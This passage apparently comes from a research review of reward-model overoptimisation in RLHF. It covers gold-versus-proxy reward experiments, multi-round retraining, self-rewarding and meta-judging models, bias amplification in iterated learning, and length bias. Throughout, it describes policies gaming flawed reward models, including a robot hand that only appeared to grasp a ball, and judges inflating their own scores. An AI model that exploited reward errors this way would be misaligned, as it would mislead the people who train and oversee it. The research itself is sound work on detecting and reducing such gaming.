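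Gauthier and colleagues propose to change this by adding to each response's reward an estimate of how the response will alter the reward model's later scores. With an unchanging judge, retraining lowers the score of an overrated response, so the extra term discourages the policy from exploiting errors. In tests on a small language model, a version of the method with access to the judge's preferences won 63% of decided comparisons against standard training. A version without that access won 55%, so the extra information may explain part of the larger gain. If the judge's preferences instead shifted toward the policy's outputs, using a word now would raise its reward later, and a term that accurately predicted this would encourage the policy to use the word more.

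## Experiments with an unchanging judge: overoptimisation over several rounds

If the judge's preferences stay fixed and new comparisons let the reward model recover them, a weak preference in the reward model does not reinforce itself. Experimenters can keep the judge's preferences fixed by using a judge that cannot change, usually a large reward model with frozen weights. They can then test whether the retrained reward model recovers those preferences.

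### A frozen reward model in place of people

Experimenters call the frozen model the gold reward model. It picks the better response in each pair, and they train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on its choices. They optimise the policy against the proxy alone, but score the policy's responses with both models. If the proxy's score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the policy is overoptimising. A gold model can score thousands of responses at every stage of training, whereas human judges would have to make a new batch of comparisons for each check, large enough to detect small differences.

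The gold model's scores count as the truth, including any biases they contain. If they slightly favour long answers, a policy that learns to write longer answers will score higher. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) acknowledge in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that their design doesn't capture any mismatch between what judges choose and what people want. They cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If a gold model also gave that behaviour a high score, the experiment would count it as a success.

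### How gold reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion. In most runs the policy had 1.2 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always choosing the response that it scored higher. Most runs had no KL penalty. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward followed

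R = d(α − κd) for best-of-N, and

R = d(α − κ log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and κ (β in the original paper) come from fitting the curves and differ between the two methods. A larger κ makes the decline start sooner. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

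Under reinforcement learning, gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/κ − 1). With illustrative values of α = 1 and κ = 0.4, the peak is a gain of 1.8 at a KL of 20. Lowering κ to 0.3 moves the peak to a gain of 3.1 at a KL of 106, so a modest change in κ greatly changes how far developers can safely optimise. In the experiments, κ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while α hardly changed.

More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no equally clean formula for this effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results, but training four times on the same comparisons did not.

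The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, since it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. This is some reason to take experiments on small policies seriously, although Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they thought this might depend on their training settings.

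Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds a similar rise and fall with these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of gold reward. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning had half the error of a curve quadratic in KL, but their best-of-N formula, which is quadratic in d, fitted about as well. The evidence is therefore stronger for the rise and fall than for the logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula.

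Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the effect of several rounds. Suppose developers cover the same total distance d in k equal rounds and retrain the reward model after each. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − κ log(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(α − κ log d + κ log k).

In the example with κ = 0.4, a single round that stops at its peak gains 1.8. Over the same distance, two rounds gain 3.0, three gain 3.8 and four gain 4.3, so each extra round adds less than the one before. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction and left experiments with several rounds to future work. They expected the prediction to fail once rounds became very short.

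### Four rounds with a frozen judge

Wolf and colleagues ran such an experiment. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 million or 160 million, and their gold judge had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark, and trained a new reward model from the same initial weights. They then optimised the policy for 6,000 steps of PPO, scoring its answers to 2,000 held-out instructions every 300 steps. They ran one configuration with four random seeds and the rest with eight.

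They compared several ways of making three decisions:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Which comparisons train the reward model | all rounds pooled; the latest round only; a sample from all rounds, kept at the size of one round |
| Which reward the policy maximises | the latest reward model; the mean score of all reward models so far; their lowest score; a single model with their averaged weights |
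| Where the policy starts each round | the original fine-tuned model; the previous round's final policy; a blend of the previous round's initial and final policies |

When Wolf and colleagues pooled comparisons and restarted the policy from the original model, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. The gold score at a given KL also rose, but for most methods the gains flattened after about three rounds. Gold scores turned negative beyond a KL of about 200 in the first round, but by the fourth they stayed positive even at high KL for every way of combining comparisons that the researchers tried.

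Pooling worked best, especially at KL values between 50 and 200. Wolf and colleagues attribute its lead to the amount of data, since by the fourth round pooling gave the reward model four times as much as the other two options did. But more data cannot fully explain the improvement since round one, because the other options prevented the collapse with a training set of the original size. Comparisons of newer responses must also have helped. Pooling also suits a judge that never changes, because the judge's first-round choices are still correct in the fourth round.

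The first reward model may have been unusually easy to improve. It learned from comparisons on 1,000 instructions, fewer than Gao and colleagues' reward models needed before they started to learn much. Meta's Llama 2 team had over a million comparisons, so a production system would probably start with a better reward model and gain less from the second round.

Average scores can also hide errors among the highest-scoring responses, which optimisation makes more likely. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the whole distribution of proxy scores with that of gold scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and spread. In every round, the two distributions diverged again once the policy's responses differed enough from those in the training data. The effect was strongest in the first round, but some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every option.

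### Combining reward models

In these experiments, averaging the scores of all the reward models so far did not clearly beat using the latest one, even though an ensemble might protect against errors that only one of its members makes. Averaging the models' weights did slightly better at intermediate KL values, and it avoids running several models at once. None of these methods matched pooling the comparisons when the reward models had 70 million parameters.

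With 160 million parameters, the mean and lowest-score ensembles improved more than the other methods and came close to pooling by the fourth round. Wolf and colleagues point out that their ensembles are unusual because each member was trained on a different policy's responses. An early member was not trained on the newest responses, so it may score them inaccurately. A larger model may generalise better to such responses, which would explain why size helped, but the experiments do not test this.

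### Restarting the policy or continuing it

Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the safest choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to lost entropy, meaning that the policy's responses had become too uniform to improve with further training. The policy improved every round when they combined comparisons in the same way but restarted it.

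Blended policies improved steadily on average but did not catch up with restarted ones. In the runs with the worst early overoptimisation, the policy did not recover with blending either. Blending worked better with the larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues suspect that it might match restarting after more rounds.

The KL penalty can hardly explain why restarts were safer. Its coefficient was 0.0001, so even at a KL of 200 it subtracted only 0.02 from the reward. A more likely reason is that a restart discards everything the policy has learned about exploiting earlier reward models, while the corrected reward model carries over. However, the policy also loses its real improvements and has to learn them again.

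This result conflicts with the prediction by Gao and colleagues. Their formula adds up the distances covered in successive rounds, so it describes a policy that continues from where it stopped, and it predicts that this policy will keep gaining. But it also assumes that the policy can still learn at the start of each round, and the continued policies apparently could not.

These experiments support the view that retraining on fresh labels from a stable judge tends to correct a reward model's errors. If exploiting an error had strengthened it, the gap between proxy and gold scores would have widened over the rounds. But Wolf and colleagues tracked overall scores, not individual features, so a preference for one word could have grown while larger errors shrank. The policy was also tiny by current standards.

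Theory does not guarantee that the gap will keep narrowing either. Wolf and colleagues note that Perdomo and colleagues' convergence condition generally fails in this setting, because a small change in the reward model can produce a large change in the best policy.

### Larger models

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports experiments with policies of up to 6.9 billion parameters and a frozen judge of 8 billion. The judge labelled about 278,000 pairs of responses from the original policy, and the researchers collected no more labels after that. After every 100,000 training samples, they retrained the reward model on the same pairs, giving more weight to responses that the current policy was more likely to produce. Training then continued from the current policy, which also became the new anchor.

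The table gives the share of comparisons that the policy won against a reference response, according to the frozen judge.

| Policy and task | Ordinary training | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
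| 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several runs. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4% over three stages.

So a continued policy doesn't have to fail. The first reward model here was trained on far more data than the one in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, and the KL coefficient was 0.05, 500 times as large, although the reward scales may differ. Both differences would help prevent the early overoptimisation that Wolf and colleagues' policies could not recover from.

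The table is weaker evidence that retraining corrected the reward model. When the researchers moved the anchor but kept the original reward model, the win rate in a single run with the smallest policy rose from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full three-stage method reached 71.7%, so about two thirds of the gain came without retraining. The reweighting was also very mild, because the researchers raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns a millionfold ratio into a difference of about 1.4%.

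More frequent retraining did not help either. Retraining after every 25,000 or 50,000 samples gave worse results than retraining after every 100,000. The researchers suspect this is because PPO also trains a second network to predict rewards, and they reset that network at each stage, so it is inaccurate at first. Gao and colleagues' formula does not account for such problems with starting a new round.

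Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) go further in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updating the reward model and the policy continually as new choices arrive. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their Gemma models matched models trained in the ordinary way on 200,000. The method also estimates the reward model's uncertainty and uses it to choose informative comparisons, so the tenfold saving can't be attributed to fresh labels alone.

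Gauthier and colleagues ran their language-model test for 500 rounds, with a 1-billion-parameter policy and a frozen judge. They trained only the last layer of the reward model, which limits how well it can learn the judge's preferences. Their modified training did better than the standard loop, but this doesn't establish that the standard loop got worse over the 500 rounds.

### One word over five rounds

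Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, followed a single feature over five rounds. They trained a language model so that its better responses tended to contain an irrelevant keyword. The judge, GPT-4.1, never changed. When two responses had similar content, it chose the one without the keyword 79.4% of the time, a reward edge of about −1.35 for the keyword.

The first reward model nevertheless learned to favour the keyword, by an average of about 0.6 on similar pairs. In its training data, the keyword appeared mostly in responses that won for other reasons, and a comparison records which response won but not why. A reward model can therefore learn a preference opposite to the judge's.

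In each later round, Hahm and colleagues collected new comparisons from the best policy so far, added them to the old ones, trained a new reward model and restarted the policy from the original model. In each of the first three rounds, the share of responses containing the keyword rose rapidly towards 100%. It rose more slowly in the fourth round, and in the fifth the reward model largely stopped promoting the keyword. The policy's quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round, because the keyword and quality were still linked in the original model's responses.

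Hahm and colleagues attribute the correction to a change in the data. Once nearly every response from the best policy contained the keyword, most new pairs had it in both responses and so did not train the reward model to favour it. These pairs diluted the older ones in which only the winning response had the keyword. Dilution may not be the whole explanation, since in a separate test with different data, a small share of pairs with the keyword only in the winning response was enough to amplify it.

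This feedback is negative, because the spread of the keyword eventually weakened the reward model's preference for it. But the correction took four rounds of new data, even though the judge penalised the keyword from the start. A developer who stopped after three rounds would have released a model that used it in almost every response. Restarting from the original model probably helped too, because that model used the keyword in only about a fifth of its responses, which left each new reward model plenty of responses without it to reinforce. A policy continued from the third round would have produced almost no responses without it.

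## Experiments in which the judge changes with the policy

When a language model judges its own responses, the same weights produce both a feature of the responses and the preference for it. Training that changes how the model writes can therefore also change how it judges. These shared weights play the same role as Lande's covariance B. If a preference ever strengthens because its feature spreads, we should expect to see it in these experiments. To show this, experimenters would have to have the judge from each round compare the same response pairs.

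### One model as writer and judge

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, removed the separate reward model. They fine-tuned Llama 2, in its 70-billion-parameter size, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer. Each later round had four steps:

1. The model writes four responses to each new prompt.
2. The same model scores each response out of five against a written list of criteria. It does this three times, and the researchers average the scores.
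3. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a pair, unless their scores are equal.
4. The researchers train the model on the pairs with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which raises the probability of the winning response relative to the losing one.

The new model then writes and judges the answers in the next round. The table shows how often each model beat GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 choosing the winner, and how often the model's own scores ranked two human-written answers in the same order as people did.

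| Model | Win rate | Average length (characters) | Agreement with people's rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (fine-tuned only) | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| Second | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| Third | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The last column shows that training a model to write can change how it judges, since Yuan and colleagues added no judging examples after the first model. They call the improvement in both writing and judging "a kind of virtuous circle". The same feedback between the two could also spread a preference for length.

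Responses grew by 42% in one round and by 64% in the next. That acceleration resembles a runaway, but the second round may simply have trained the model harder, since it used 6,942 pairs rather than 3,964. Each round also started from the previous round's model, so even a fixed preference for length could lengthen responses every time. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the higher win rates.

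Every model scored the same held-out answers, so the researchers could have measured the judge's preference for length directly by counting how often each model scored the longer of two answers higher. They reported only agreement with people, which could rise whether the preference for length grew or shrank. The experiment therefore shows amplification but does not measure the feedback coefficient ψ.

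### Training the judge on its own judgments

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model compares two of its own judgments of the same response and picks the more accurate one. The researchers ran four rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, training it on both winning responses and winning judgments in the first two rounds and only on responses in the last two.

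They also tried to stop responses from getting longer. Their method chooses the shortest response with a score near the top as the winner and the longest with a score near the bottom as the loser. A parameter ρ sets the width of the two groups. If scores run from 3 to 5 and ρ is 0.4, every response above 4.2 can win and every response below 3.8 can lose.

Average response length was 1,943 characters before the first round and 1,949, 2,001, 2,064 and 2,003 after the four successive rounds. The length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 25.5% to 39.4%. Without the meta-judge, it reached 35.5%.

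Keeping the length steady took a larger ρ in later rounds. The researchers set it to zero in the first round, when they discarded pairs whose winner exceeded 2,500 characters, then to 0.32 for two rounds and finally to 0.4. With ρ at zero in the fourth round, the average length would have been 2,212 characters. This doesn't show that the judge's preference for length had grown, because the researchers tuned ρ for good results and did not track that preference. In the version without a meta-judge, ρ was zero in the second and third rounds and the length hardly changed, but the researchers stopped training early in those rounds.

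They did measure two other biases. When two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second, a rise of 3.2 in log-odds. The judge also scored more generously, with its average for responses from the original Llama 3 model rising from 4.1 to more than 4.7 after two rounds of judge training.

This is the closest of these results to Fisher's process. The feature is a high score in a judgment, the preference is the meta-judge's tendency to favor high scores, and both grew together. The original model's responses also provide a fixed set for measuring how high the judge's scores are. But the 63% and 98% were measured on each round's own judgments. By the second round, most scores were near the maximum, so the meta-judge was comparing a different kind of pair.

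The meta-judge's second bias, a tendency to choose whichever judgment came first, rose from 44% to 68%. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so coming first was not a feature that could spread through the judgments. This bias must have grown for some other reason, and the preference for high scores may have too. To find out, the researchers would need a second run in which they held the scores down.

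Rising scores crowd together at the top of a five-point scale, and the researchers report that the judge became worse at telling responses apart. Higher scores would do no harm if they all rose equally. The judge's agreement with people's rankings rose from 63.2% before the first round to a peak of 66.6% after the second, then fell to 63.0% after the fourth.

### When the reward is the model's own probability

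*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version simple enough to calculate the feedback. The reward for a response is the logarithm of its probability under the current policy, and the current policy is also the anchor. Substituting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π_next(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) × exp(β log π(y|x)) = π(y|x)^(1+β).

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and the model gives one of them 52.5% of the time. That response's log-odds are 0.1, and each round multiplies them by 1 + β. With β = 0.5, they reach 5.8 after ten rounds, so the model gives that response 99.7% of the time.

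In the two-variable model of repeated rounds, this is a ψ of 1, because the reward edge rises by as much as the log-odds do. If developers anchored to the original policy instead, the threshold for a runaway would be 1/β, or 2 in this example, and the response would settle at 55%.

The feedback strengthens whichever response the model already favours. A response that starts with a probability of 1% falls to 0.1% after one round. With this reward, a rare pet word would tend to disappear, while a slightly favoured phrasing would become dominant. A judge that follows a written list of criteria does not necessarily have this effect, since it can score an improbable response highly.

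### Weak biases in chains of learners

Cognitive scientists studied a related loop long before language models could judge their own outputs. In iterated learning, one person learns a language from examples and produces new examples for the next learner, and the only selection comes from how people learn.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, model learners who start with a prior, the probability they give each possible language before hearing any examples. They update it with Bayes' rule, so a language's new probability is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability that it would produce the examples. Samplers are learners who then choose a language at random according to these updated probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish proved that in a long chain of samplers, the frequency of each language converges to its prior probability,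 however many examples each learner hears. If the prior gives one of two languages 51%, learners end up speaking it 51% of the time.

The outcome changes if every learner picks the likeliest language. Suppose the two languages agree about half of the time, speakers make mistakes 5% of the time, and each learner hears one example. When the example fits both languages equally well, a learner with a 51% prior always picks the favoured one. A learner whose teacher speaks the other language therefore switches to the favoured one 52.5% of the time, while a learner whose teacher speaks the favoured one abandons it only 2.5% of the time. In the long run, the favoured language's share is

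0.525 / (0.525 + 0.025) ≈ 95%.

A prior of 60% would give the same 95%. This result depends only on which language the prior favours, as long as the prior is weak enough for a clear example to outweigh it.

Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, find a larger effect in a model with 256 possible languages. Each language puts each of four meanings into one of four classes, much as verbs belong to classes that form the past tense in different ways. The four completely regular languages, which put every meaning in one class, have a combined prior of 2.3%. When learners pick the likeliest language after ten examples, the combined share of these four rises to 58%. After only three examples it rises to 84%, because the prior has more influence when there is less evidence. The same three researchers published the contrast between the two kinds of learner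 in 2007, and the course notes *simlang reading 8* present it as a limit on Griffiths and Kalish's proof.

In all these models, every learner starts with the same prior. The language becomes much more regular while the bias towards regularity stays as weak as before, as sensory bias predicts. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* describes a simulation in which the bias could also evolve. Whether the population began with a strong bias or none, it ended with a very weak one, yet almost everyone spoke the favoured type of language. We therefore can't infer how strong a bias is from how common its result is.

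Real populations are more complex than a chain with one learner per generation. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* reviews models in which people learn from several others. In these models, the difference between the two kinds of learner can change. When learners in a chain have different biases, the stronger biases tend to prevail. A developer who uses several judges with different preferences might see something similar.

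### Iterated learning in language models

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, apply this theory to language models that learn from each other's outputs. They prove that if each learner in a long chain picks the most likely hypothesis, the chain settles on one with a higher prior probability than any similar hypothesis. If a filter between generations removes unsuitable hypotheses, the chain settles on the one with the highest prior probability among those that pass. A judge can act as this filter, so a good judge can prevent a bad bias from taking over.

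Their direct test used a puzzle about which objects turn on a light. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral each saw a few examples, such as the light being on when A, B and C are present and off when only B is, and stated a rule. The model then produced new examples from its rule, and a fresh copy of the model inferred a rule from those. The researchers report that the results support the theory's predictions. No weights changed, so every copy had the same prior. The experiment therefore tests how a fixed bias affects a chain of models, with ψ set to zero by design.

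Fine-tuning may behave differently from learning within a prompt. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) repeats the loop with fine-tuning on 50,000 passages per generation, far more than human participants see in experiments of this kind. It treats the larger sample as slowing the amplification of bias without removing it.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found much less amplification in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, mystical bliss or sycophancy. In each later cycle, they fine-tuned the original model on outputs from the previous cycle's model. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait from 1 to 100, and a run counted as amplification if the score rose by at least 15 points in the fourth cycle or later. The traits usually persisted or faded. When the models trained on free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs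 showed amplification.

The exceptions among models trained on chat responses were fragile. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples, but faded almost to zero when it had trained on 26. None of ten repetitions from the 24-example model, each with a different random seed, reproduced the growth, while five of ten repetitions for sycophancy did. Some models that amplified a trait became incoherent, and the most superstitiously optimistic one replied almost entirely in emojis.

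These results may be consistent with Ren and colleagues' theory, which predicts growth in whatever the original model already favours. Roe and colleagues implanted traits that an ordinary chat model rarely shows, and a chain that returns to the original model's prior should lose such traits.

### A rule that always prefers the newest model

Roe and colleagues also simulated users whose taste follows the model. In each cycle, they trained on pairs in which the previous model's response always beat the original model's. When training continued from the previous model, superstitious optimism and mystical bliss increased over the cycles in many settings, sometimes to an extreme. The responses usually stayed coherent, although sentences became much shorter. When every cycle restarted from the original model, the traits grew only with a large dataset and a constant learning rate, and they stopped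 growing after the second cycle.

This rule builds the feedback into the experiment. The reward that best fits such pairs is

r(x, y) = log[π_previous(y|x) / π_original(y|x)].

If the two models differ only in how often they show the trait, the trait's reward edge equals the rise in its log-odds since the start, so ψ is again 1. The experiment shows what would happen if users' preferences kept pace with the model, but it does not test whether they do.

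The result also shows that real training can be far from the ideal formula. With ideal training, each continued cycle would multiply the rise by 1 + β and each restarted cycle by β. One of their continued runs used a penalty coefficient of 0.1, which makes β 10, so at that setting the trait should have run away even with restarts. In practice, a cycle trained on perhaps a hundred examples moves the model much less. The effective β may therefore be below 1, which would explain why restarting stopped the growth.

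Restarts therefore helped here, as they did in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. But if the judge were a separate model that kept changing, its stronger preference would carry over into the next round despite the restart.

### Judges that favour their own relatives

A judge that never changes can still start with a preference for the policy's style if the two models are related. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studies judges that assess models trained on synthetic data, where the judge may be the model that generated the data, a model derived from it, or another model in the same family. Across several models and benchmarks, judges favoured the student models related to them, and the researchers found this bias harder to detect than previously known biases.

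A judge may score a related model highly because that model is better, rather than out of favouritism. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, controls for this by comparing each judge with human raters and with six unrelated judges. In an invented example, people choose the related model's response 52% of the time, the unrelated judges 55% and the related judge 60%. The related judge exceeds the human rate by 8 points and the unrelated judges exceed it by 3, so the related judge's self-preference is 5 points. That is a reward edge of about 0.2, twice that of the pet word.

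Neither study follows a judge through successive rounds of training, so neither measures ψ. If developers keep the same judge, its preference for a related model is part of the starting preference, b₀. If they replace the judge each round with the newest policy, or with a model trained on that policy's outputs, this preference could change with the policy. An experimenter could separate these effects by training one copy of a policy with a frozen judge and another with an updated judge, then comparing the two judges' preferences.

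Without such a comparison, growing favouritism is easy to mistake for a strengthening preference. In *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini repeatedly criticised and rewrote their own responses. Over ten steps, their estimates of the improvement rose much faster than the measured improvement. But the models were not trained along the way, so each judge had the same weights at the tenth step as at the first. The growing gap therefore looks more like overoptimisation against a fixed judge.

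## Experiments on response length

A program can count the tokens (words or parts of words) in a response, and almost every pair of responses differs in length. Researchers have therefore measured the preference for length in judges' comparisons, reward models' scores and policies' responses. They have found three separate reasons why responses grow longer: judges may prefer longer answers, reward models may exaggerate that preference, and some training algorithms lengthen text regardless of the reward.

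### How much of the reward gain came from length

*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reported a strong correlation between length and score among 4,000 responses scored by an ordinary reward model. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's benefit came from such a correlation. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions, and Stack uses upvotes on a technical question-and-answer site. RLCD has no judge, because a model writes the winning responses when instructed to be helpful and the losing ones when instructed to be unhelpful.

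One experiment compared the average reward of responses from before and after PPO within length bins 20 tokens wide. Any reward gain within a bin cannot come from a shift to longer responses.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
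| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

WebGPT's comparisons had the weakest preference for length, equivalent to a reward advantage of about 0.23 for the longer response. Yet all but 2% of the reward gain on WebGPT came from length. That figure is uncertain because few responses from before and after PPO were of similar length. With a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together, the share not due to length was still only 15%. Length may have contributed less on Stack because the responses there were already close to the length limit.

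Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length, which was set above the starting model's average. Simulated judges built from OpenAI's models preferred the new responses to those of the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Training with the learned reward models gave win rates of 58%, 58% and 63%.

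The judges' preference for longer responses can't fully explain this. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave even longer responses on WebGPT and RLCD, but these won only 48% and 52% of the time. Training for length must therefore have changed something else as well. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy learned to write more descriptive answers. When they removed the penalty, the win rates fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

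### Reward models that exaggerate the judge's preference

Balancing the training comparisons by length does not always remove a reward model's preference for longer responses. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The policy trained with the new reward model wrote shorter responses than the starting model and beat the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT the correlation also disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, which suggests that the imbalance in the comparisons does not fully explain the preference.

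The reward models had learned little from most pairs. Their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, usually favoured the longer response. Singhal and colleagues conclude that a small set of easy, length-biased examples may dominate the training.

Measuring the exaggeration requires pairs of responses that differ in only one feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built such pairs for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each response to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Each pair consisted of these two rewrites, which helps cancel any other changes the model makes. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority verdicts with those of four reward models and three AI judges.

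Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time and the version with a list 89.5% of the time. People also liked lists, so the two preferences were close. The reward models and people disagreed most about jargon and vagueness, on more than half of the pairs.

These percentages show how often the longer response scores higher, not by how much. Suppose people pick the longer of two otherwise equal responses 52.5% of the time. A reward model that learned this preference perfectly would score the longer one higher by 0.1 every time. The percentage would then be 100%, even though the reward model hadn't exaggerated the preference. The experimenters would also need to report the average difference in score.

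Differences in direction are more informative. On average, the presence of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's, so the reward model tended to favour features that people slightly disliked. In a sample of the reward models' training data, responses with jargon beat responses without it 54.4% of the time. People liked jargon less when it was the main difference between two responses, so it may have won in the training data because it accompanied other merits, as the keyword did in the experiment by Hahm and colleagues.

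Newer reward models don't always favour length. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems. The oldest identified the correct solution 84% of the time when it was verbose and 50% when it was concise. The four newer models all did better when the correct solution was concise. One of them identified it 81% of the time when it was concise and 56% when it was verbose. This may be specific to maths, where extra words add little to a correct solution.

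### Length beyond the training data

A policy trained with DPO implicitly defines a reward equal to λ times the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the anchor. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) used this reward to find out where the preference for length arises. They trained 2.8-billion-parameter models on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons and on summaries of Reddit posts.

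The winning responses in the data were slightly longer than the losing ones, at 79.6 against 75.7 tokens for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. The trained policies' responses were about twice as long on average. On the dialogue task, length had almost doubled within the first tenth of a pass through the data, which was when the win rate peaked. Length and KL divergence kept rising after that.

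The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on responses in the training data, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on the policy's own responses, which were longer. Most of the excess preference therefore appeared where the reward had to extrapolate beyond the training data.

Retraining on the policy's longer responses should therefore bring the reward model's preference for length down towards the judge's own, which would make ψ negative at first and close to zero later. The narrowing gap between proxy and gold scores in Wolf and colleagues' four rounds fits this prediction, but those scores don't separate length from other qualities. If the judge prefers long answers, retraining will preserve that preference. *ODIN* (2024), a paper on removing length bias from reward models, similarly argues that collecting fresh comparisons works only if developers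 can control the raters' biases.

Responses eventually stop growing even if the reward model still prefers longer ones. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports experiments in which an ordinary PPO policy's responses approached the maximum length the model could generate. Penalising disagreement within an ensemble of reward models did not prevent this, but optimising the ensemble's lowest score kept responses shorter.

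Singhal, Park and their colleagues measured the initial preference, b₀, and its effect on one round of optimisation. They did not follow the preference over several rounds, so their results don't give ψ for length. Growth in length alone doesn't determine ψ either, because text can lengthen without training. In a test described in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of AI-written code, coding agents repeatedly extended their own programs, and the code became more verbose in most runs. Instructions to write good code lowered the initial verbosity but not the rate at which it grew.

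### Algorithms that lengthen text whatever the reward

A policy can also write longer responses when length is not part of the reward. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) traced one such effect to GRPO's division by response length. GRPO samples several responses to a question and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. It then divides each response's contribution to the update by the number of tokens in that response.

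Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, which is divided equally among each answer's tokens. Each token receives a push of −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones, because each of their tokens receives a larger positive push. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) points out that training only on correct answers therefore favours shorter responses, while training only on incorrect ones favours longer responses.

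Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source versions of PPO they examined, although PPO's formula does not include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every text block has the same length and the division is harmless.

They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They compared ordinary GRPO with a corrected version that does not divide by length or by the standard deviation. With the corrected version, responses still became longer while the reward was rising, so some of the growth was probably useful. With ordinary GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had started to level off. The corrected version largely prevented this and made incorrect answers much shorter.

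DPO may have a similar flaw. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimisation is itself sensitive to length, and reports that a correction shortened responses by 10% to 40% while improving performance.

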